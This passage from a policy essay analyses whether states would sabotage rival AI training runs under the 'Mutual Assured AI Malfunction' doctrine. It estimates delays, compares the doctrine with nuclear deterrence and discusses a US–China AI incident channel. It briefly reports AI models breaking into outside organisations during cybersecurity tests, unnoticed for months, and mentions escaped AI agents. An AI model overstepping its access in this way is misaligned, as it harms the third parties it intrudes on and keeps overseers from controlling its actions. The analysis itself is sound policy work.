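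Hendrycks's own choice of red line fits an attack on data centres running finished models better than an attack on a training run. MIRI quotes a post in which his example is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion. Those AIs would be finished models, so to enforce the line a state would have to shut down the data centres running them, whether or not a new model was being trained there.

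Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a rival might not notice in time if the recursion moved quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts the recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. A state that acts earlier will have less evidence that the run was dangerous, and its attack will look more like sabotage of an ordinary training run.

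Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and deployment. During training, the model generates attempts for a program to score, which is much the same work as answering users, and a developer may use the same software for both. An attacker who damaged that software could disrupt training and public service together. An outside observer who saw a data centre running a model at full capacity might not know whether the developer was training the model or serving users.

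Supporters of MAIM could accept all this by claiming more broadly that states would attack AI development, including a company's internal use of its models, before they attacked services for the public. This claim is easier to defend and closer to what Hendrycks and his colleagues wrote. But it also makes it harder to spare consumers, as they wanted, because a company can use the same chips for customers and for its own research on the same day.

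### What states have done so far

States have shown a clear interest in stealing from AI companies. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding of taking thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. Mahmood's brief also describes how a Chinese group called SweetSpecter has tried since at least 2024 to break into OpenAI with personalised fraudulent emails. A state could later use an agent inside a company or a stolen password for sabotage, but neither case involved any reported damage to training.

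Lack of opportunity is probably not the whole explanation. In December 2026, the Financial Times described Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers. Security reviews had placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' summary of the story, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*.

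The known attacks on data centres in 2026 were open, physical and part of existing wars. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes damage to buildings, loss of power and flooding from fire-suppression systems. Most customers recovered from backups or copies in other regions, which supports the idea that attacking deployment mainly interrupts service. But in September, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. A developer that kept all its checkpoints in one place could lose a run in the same way.

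In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. Ukraine then hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

Two of the Yandex sites handled both ordinary cloud services and AI. Ukraine struck the buildings that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which used American A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the strikes to set back Russian AI further but to have very little effect on the global race, since Russia was already far behind.

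Neither Iran nor Ukraine appears to have been trying to stop a training run, and neither escalated gradually from covert tampering to bombing. Both were already at war, so the risk of provoking retaliation mattered less than it would between the United States and China in peacetime. Their conduct is weak evidence about a covert campaign between those two powers, but better evidence that consumer use will not deter states at war from attacking a data centre.

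Simulations give some reason to expect sabotage. Abecassis reports that in two series of tabletop exercises about advanced AI, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Progress slowed on both sides but did not stop. However, people who join an exercise about superintelligence already accept that it matters, and real leaders may not.

Hendrycks acknowledged this gap in March 2025, when he said he was describing how the world might look later, not how China was thinking at the time. In their 2026 report, Banerjee and Aarne likewise consider state sabotage of AI unlikely at current capability levels. They argue that the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and that AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. Those conditions would explain the apparent restraint. They note that past state sabotage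 has targeted military technology or critical infrastructure. They expect AI to become more like both, and think sabotage would then become likely.

### What silence can show

No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run. This is strong evidence that the most severe kinds of attack have not happened, because people would notice if someone bombed a leading AI company's main data centre or cut its power for weeks.

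The absence of publicly known cases is much weaker evidence about covert tampering. If each act of sabotage has an independent chance *p* of becoming public, the chance that all *n* stay secret is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10% chance of exposure, five attacks would all stay secret 59% of the time, and twenty would do so 12% of the time. Someone who initially thought five attacks and no attacks were equally likely should therefore lower the probability of five from 50% to 37% if no cases become public. If each attack had a 50% chance of exposure, the probability would fall to 3%.

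Recent experience suggests that intrusions may well go unnoticed when nobody is looking for them. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations as early as April 2026. The company found out only in the summer, when it audited 141,006 past cybersecurity tests after hearing about OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, observed that Anthropic found the break-ins because it had started looking. Nobody had tried to hide these accidents, whereas a state would try to hide an attack. fast16 stayed out of public view for about two decades.

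The lack of reported attacks might also mean that states have tried and achieved too little to notice, or that they have not yet had enough skilled people to try. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks the main limit has been a shortage of human experts, and that AI will ease it. If he is right, the lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence about what states will do in the next few years than about what they have done so far.

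## How much delay sabotage would buy and whether the threat of it deters

A single successful attack on a training run would probably delay a state's rival by weeks or a few months. That could matter a great deal at a critical moment, but threatening so short a delay is a weak way to keep a rival from building superintelligence at all.

### The delay from one corrupted run

Take a run planned for 54 days, the period over which Meta counted interruptions to Llama 3's pretraining. An intruder starts corrupting the weights after day 20, and nobody notices until the finished model does badly. The developer has to return to the checkpoint from day 20 and repeat 34 days of work. It should also find the fault first, or the repeat may fail in the same way. The delay is therefore

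(day of discovery − day the corruption began) + time for diagnosis

If diagnosis takes ten days, which is a guess, the delay is 44 days. Meta's engineers traced accidental numerical errors within hours or days, while ByteDance dismissed its intern one to three months after the first alleged tampering. The spacing of checkpoints matters much less. A developer that kept a checkpoint every 5,000 steps in a 450,000-step run, as the K2 Team usually did, would lose at most another 0.6 days.

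| What happens | Training to repeat (days) | Diagnosis (days) | Delay (days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discovery at the end of the run | 34 | 10 | 44 |
| Discovery three days after the corruption begins | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Discovery at the end, with no checkpoint the developer trusts | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Discovery at the end, with the repeat on twice as many chips | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| A second, identical attack on the repeat | 68 | 20 | 88 |

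Early detection prevents most of the lost training, and diagnosis then accounts for most of the delay. In the third row, engineers know the model is bad but can't tell when the trouble began, so they may restart from scratch even though the first 20 days of training were sound.

All these figures assume that the developer discards the damaged work, which it would do only if no quicker fix worked. If the corruption did as much harm as wasting a tenth of the training data, five or six more days of training might make up for it. An attacker who wants to cause the full 44-day delay has to do enough damage that the model isn't worth repairing, but not so much that somebody notices in the first week.

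A second attack would be harder than the first, because the developer would be looking for it. If the attacker had an even chance of spoiling each repeat in the same way, the average total delay would be 88 days. If every discovery also halved the attacker's chances next time, the average would fall to about 72 days. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the possibility that attackers could run out of usable methods as each side strengthens its defences.

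Large developers also have more than one run under way. If a comparable model is due to finish 20 days after the corrupted one, the company can release that model instead and lose 20 days at most. This protection fails if both runs use the same malicious library or firmware. It also fails if the company has to take chips from its other runs to repeat the damaged one, since that delays another model.

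### What 44 days are worth

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best Chinese open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. An attack that caused a 44-day delay would close about half of that gap, and two such attacks would close almost all of it.

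The three-month gap is only a rough guide to how far apart the American and Chinese national programmes are. Raschka compared publicly available models, and developers in either country may have better ones they have not released. Benchmark scores also leave out how many chips a country has, which determines how many copies of a model it can run. Estimates of the gap also vary with time and method. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025.

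More importantly, several American companies share the lead over China, and a corrupted run delays only one of them. If an attacker spoiled OpenAI's run, Anthropic or Google might already have a model nearly as good, in which case the American lead would hardly change. To delay the country by 44 days, the attacker would have to hit every leading developer at about the same time. A delay could even slow the Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models.

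The same delay could matter much more in the future. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out that when AI speeds up AI research, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. If research ran ten times as fast, 44 days would bring as much progress as 440 days do now. A state would therefore gain most by attacking during that period, if it still had access.

### Destroying the chips

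Physical attacks on AI chips and the factories that make them would cause longer delays than cyberattacks, roughly one to five years in one published model. The model covers lost computing capacity but not corrupted weights or data, so it shows how much delay a state could gain by attacking openly.

The model first forecasts how much computing power the United States and China will have. China's share of the world total starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming export controls tighten. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and they arrive faster when researchers have more chips. The delay is the extra time the victim needs to train an AI system of a given capability. The model also assumes that the victim keeps racing and that someone keeps paying for new data centres, although private investors might well be frightened off.

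Under these assumptions, destroying existing data centres once achieves little. If a country's stock of chips doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves the factories working, after a year the country has 1.1 times its original stock instead of twice as much, so it is about ten months behind. After two years it has 3.1 times its original stock instead of four, and is about four months behind. After three years the lag is only two months.

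Attacking the chip factories causes a much longer delay, nearly ten times as long at its peak. But this works best early, before anyone has strong evidence that the rival's project is dangerous, because later the victim already has most of the chips it needs. The most effective strategy in the model is to destroy 90% of the existing chips and then 90% of each month's new ones indefinitely, which would mean a continuing war.

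The victim can also recover much of the lost time by giving 90% of its surviving chips to its leading company. In the model, this nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack on the factories alone, the leading company could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. Even the heaviest attacks never caused more than three years of delay if they came in the last year before superintelligence.

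These figures rest on very uncertain forecasts of AI progress, and they would change a lot under a different assumption about how quickly algorithms improve. The comparison with covert sabotage is more robust, because corrupting a run leaves the chips, the factories and the researchers' knowledge intact. A year's delay is more than eight times as long as the 44 days in the example, but causing it would take attacks on dozens of targets in a nuclear-armed country.

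### A threat has to be known

An attack can delay a rival's training run without the rival learning of it, but the threat of an attack deters only if the rival knows about the threat beforehand, believes it and changes its plans.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that deterrence requires each side to know the other is ready to sabotage its projects. Yet covert attacks, which leave few signs, come early on their escalation ladder. A state could prove its ability by showing a rival that it had broken into a training cluster. But while a missile still works after being displayed, the state would usually lose its secret access because the rival would fix the vulnerability.

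States can partly get around this by relying on reputation. The United States and Israel are widely held responsible for Stuxnet, so other states don't need to see their current tools to take them seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage makes a project less attractive no matter who the attacker is.

This holds only if the developer suspects sabotage. A developer that blames its own engineers for a failed run loses time but receives no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also want the rival to learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line, and it can't learn that from a failure it considers accidental. The attacker therefore has to choose between keeping each operation secret and using it as a warning.

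Such a short delay also weakens the threat. A developer that saw a 50% chance of losing 44 days would expect to lose 22 days on average. Few companies would give up a frontier model to avoid that, and a government that believed the model could secure its dominance would be even less likely to.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction takes its name from mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made the nuclear version work and doubt that AI sabotage has any of them to the same degree. The table shows their doubts alongside Hendrycks and Khoja's answers.

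| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Doubt about AI sabotage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable act | AI advances in small steps, none of which is clearly the forbidden one | Fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and vague lines can deter as well |
| States can see an attack coming | Developers may hide or disperse their computing | Rivals can agree on inspections and other checks |
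| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | Sabotage can deter without a known culprit |
| The victim can still strike back | Nobody knows what an AI-assisted first strike could destroy | States would act before a project succeeds, not after an attack |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Developers can rebuild sites or move a run | Frontier projects are vulnerable now and expensive to protect |
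| Weapons do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape control | That danger gives rivals a further reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think this way yet | Intelligence agencies already watch rivals, and norms will change |

A country that sabotages a project in advance does not need weapons that can survive an attack, which makes the comparison with nuclear deterrence much weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja say American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel. But that case is better evidence that sabotage delays a project than that the threat of it deters one, since Iran went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet.

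Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the saboteur may itself be afraid to act, an objection that does not depend on the nuclear comparison. If the United States promised severe retaliation and made its projects hard to damage, China would be risking a great deal for an attack that might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state facing total domination would take large risks to prevent it. That is plausible if the state is convinced it is about to lose everything, but a state that is only worried, and could gain six weeks at best, has less reason to take the risk.

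### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers that rivals will not be able to observe each other well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from a new algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data. A breakthrough might spread through a company faster than spies could report it. Intelligence agencies would have to track at least a dozen American frontier developers, many with several sites, and governments would have good reason to spread false information about their own progress.

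The access a spy needs to judge a rival's progress can also be used to steal the rival's work. A government that discovers a spy in its leading company can't easily tell whether the spy came to watch, steal or sabotage.

Arnold's greatest fear is that uncertainty would lead each side to strike first. A government that thinks its rival may attack on suspicion alone has a reason to attack first. The rival can reason the same way, so even a false suspicion puts pressure on both to attack.

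The risk of a false alarm would add up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a government reviewed its rival's progress every month and had an independent 1% chance each time of wrongly concluding that superintelligence was close. The chance of at least one false alarm in five years would be about 45%. Governments could lower the risk by requiring confirmation from several sources, but that would take time and cause them to miss more real breakthroughs.

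Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the race to superintelligence, not their proposal. They argue that without agreed rules, frightened states would spy on each other and might attack anyway, and that talks, inspections and escalation steps known in advance would make mistakes less likely.

The AI race would probably be dangerous with or without a plan to deter rivals by threatening sabotage. But a government that promises to sabotage any project past a certain point gives its own agencies a reason to prepare attacks and its rival a reason to hide its work. Whether the plan makes the race safer depends on whether inspections begin before the threats are made.

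### Red lines and the time left to act

MIRI's David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing a red line. The state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and it must have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must respond to incentives.

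Abecassis finds problems with most of these. He expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, because developers can return to a version from before the damage. He also considers the argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. States could avoid this by threatening something easy to find, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be much closer to blackmail or war.

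Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country would need to advance secretly past the permitted level. The threat of sabotage works only if the other side can notice and respond faster than that. If breakout takes 90 days, spies need 60 days to confirm it and an attack then takes 45 days to prepare, the attack comes 15 days too late. A state that already had access to the right cluster could skip most of the preparation, so states have a reason to break in long before any crisis.

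Breakout could be quick if a developer can turn an existing model into a dangerous one with a little post-training. Barnett and Scher note that a large pretraining run would be easier to notice and sabotage. They suggest slowing breakout by dismantling data centres or chip factories, and making it easier to detect through agreed monitoring. With enough of these measures, the arrangement would rely mainly on arms control, with sabotage as a last resort.

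Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take long enough for rivals to intervene, and they argue that red lines don't have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would prompt a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This is weak evidence that vague red lines deter attacks, because rivals may have left the grid alone for many other reasons, but it does show that governments sometimes accept vague threats.

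Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful even if it can't stop a determined rival. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push developers towards safer ones. Protecting a project from sabotage also takes money that would otherwise go into research, even if no attack comes. These benefits are more modest than preventing superintelligence, but they seem more achievable. Both sides of this dispute also want better monitoring. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories and large collections of chips that frontier training requires, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that monitoring could support earlier lines.

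### RAND's case against the threat

Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their main objections. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. A government would have no obvious threshold for attacking, and the evidence would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Both sides would watch each other with growing suspicion, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

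The point about hundreds of targets applies to physical attacks. A state could corrupt a training run by reaching a few systems at one company, so covert sabotage is easier to threaten credibly. It also does much less damage, which strengthens another of RAND's objections. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the researchers' argument that stopping a project voluntarily is about as bad for a state as losing it to an attack, so the threat gives the state little reason to stop. If the attack delays the project by only 44 days, going ahead is clearly the better choice for a state that wants the technology.

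Hendrycks and Khoja respond that if the rival carried on after a covert attack, other states would escalate, and that a rival that ignored them would confirm its hostile intentions. They doubt that any government would continue no matter what. Covert sabotage would then deter mainly by signaling that worse attacks could follow. That makes the threat only as believable as the physical attacks behind it, which RAND considers the least credible.

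The two sides also disagree about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, with large gains in some fields and slow ones in others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still need time to make new products. No single moment would let one country dominate the rest, so a preventive attack would never be justified. On this view, both the threat of sabotage and the fear behind it are unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, in which case governments may attack with or without a written doctrine.

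### One analyst's estimate

Delaney, who co-wrote the critique with Wildeford, later put numbers on the argument. To the 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power and the 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, he added a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

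These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and adding ten percentage points to each raises the total to 39%, while subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. Delaney's reasons for doubt include Chinese experts' scepticism that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, and China's history of "final warnings" that led to little action. But he also thinks a determined China could do serious damage without nuclear weapons, and that most Americans would care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about winning the race.

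The six-month requirement would be hard to meet through covert sabotage. If each successful corruption caused a 44-day delay, as in the example, an attacker would need more than four of them, and would have to repeat them at each leading company. Delaney's second premise probably depends on his more violent options, such as cutting cables or striking data centres. His 25% figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely anyone is to tamper with a training run.

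### When better security makes a rival more dangerous

If a developer protects its training runs well, covert sabotage is less likely to succeed, and a rival desperate to stop the project may turn to missiles instead. The rival may also read the new defences as a sign that the developer is planning something dangerous. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, where one side's steps to protect itself make the other side feel less safe.

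For this reason Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortifying data centres against sabotage. They base this on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both remained vulnerable. Delaney says that people who favour this approach should not aim for the highest of RAND's five security levels. Barnett and Scher describe the resulting target, which is awkward because security must be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage the data centres.

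Invented numbers show how the trade-off could work. Suppose covert sabotage has a 50% chance of causing a 44-day delay, and a physical attack has a 1% chance of causing a two-year delay. The expected delay is about 29 days. If better security cut the chance of delay from sabotage to 10% and did not affect the chance from a physical attack, the expected delay would fall to about 12 days. But if it also raised the chance from a physical attack to 3%, the expected delay would still be about 26 days. Nearly all the benefit would be lost, and the chance of war would triple.

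Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The model of attacks on computing capacity suggests that China would have great difficulty carrying them out, so losing its covert options might leave it with none it was willing to use. Deliberately weak security also creates risks that its supporters can't avoid. An intruder who can watch and sabotage a run can often copy the weights too, and criminals, rival companies and escaped AI agents can use the same weaknesses.

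RAND researchers propose protecting AI projects instead of threatening to sabotage them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and better protecting facilities, along with a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI projects. He argues that nuclear peace came from knowing that no first strike could succeed, whereas a standing threat of preventive sabotage depends on a first strike being able to succeed.

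Some kinds of protection look less threatening than others. Moving a cluster into a bunker hides it, makes it hard to bomb and could easily alarm a rival. Checking for corrupted weights every few days would cut the delay in the earlier example from 44 days to 13 without hiding anything, and a developer could do it while its government accepted inspections. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage might still object, since faster recovery weakens the threat, but they would find it harder to call such checks preparation for a bid to dominate.

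### Accidents and the US–China incident channel

Rival governments could mistake an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data centre during testing, as agents broke into other outside systems in 2026, Chinese investigators might well suspect an American intelligence agency. A government that believed its rival had promised to sabotage dangerous projects would also find it harder to accept that a training run had failed because of bad memory chips.

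In September 2026, the United States and China announced two measures that could help. The first is a regular dialogue about AI, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The second is a plan to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

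Neither government explained at the time what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

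Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were more specific about which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

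The channel would be most useful when one government knows that a company in its country has caused an accident. That government could identify the agent, send logs and confirm that the company had stopped it. But it would have to learn of the accident first. Triolo said both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Even good rules would not help if the company missed the problem, as Anthropic did for months after its models first broke into other organisations.

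A suspected attack on a training run would be much harder to settle this way. The victim would have to admit that its run had failed and might have to reveal how it trains its models. The accused government would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty, so its denial would prove almost nothing. It could offer to help examine the malware, but the victim would be reluctant to let a suspect see the evidence. The two governments could still use the channel to ask for time before anyone retaliated. That might give engineers long enough to discover that an ordinary fault had caused the failure.
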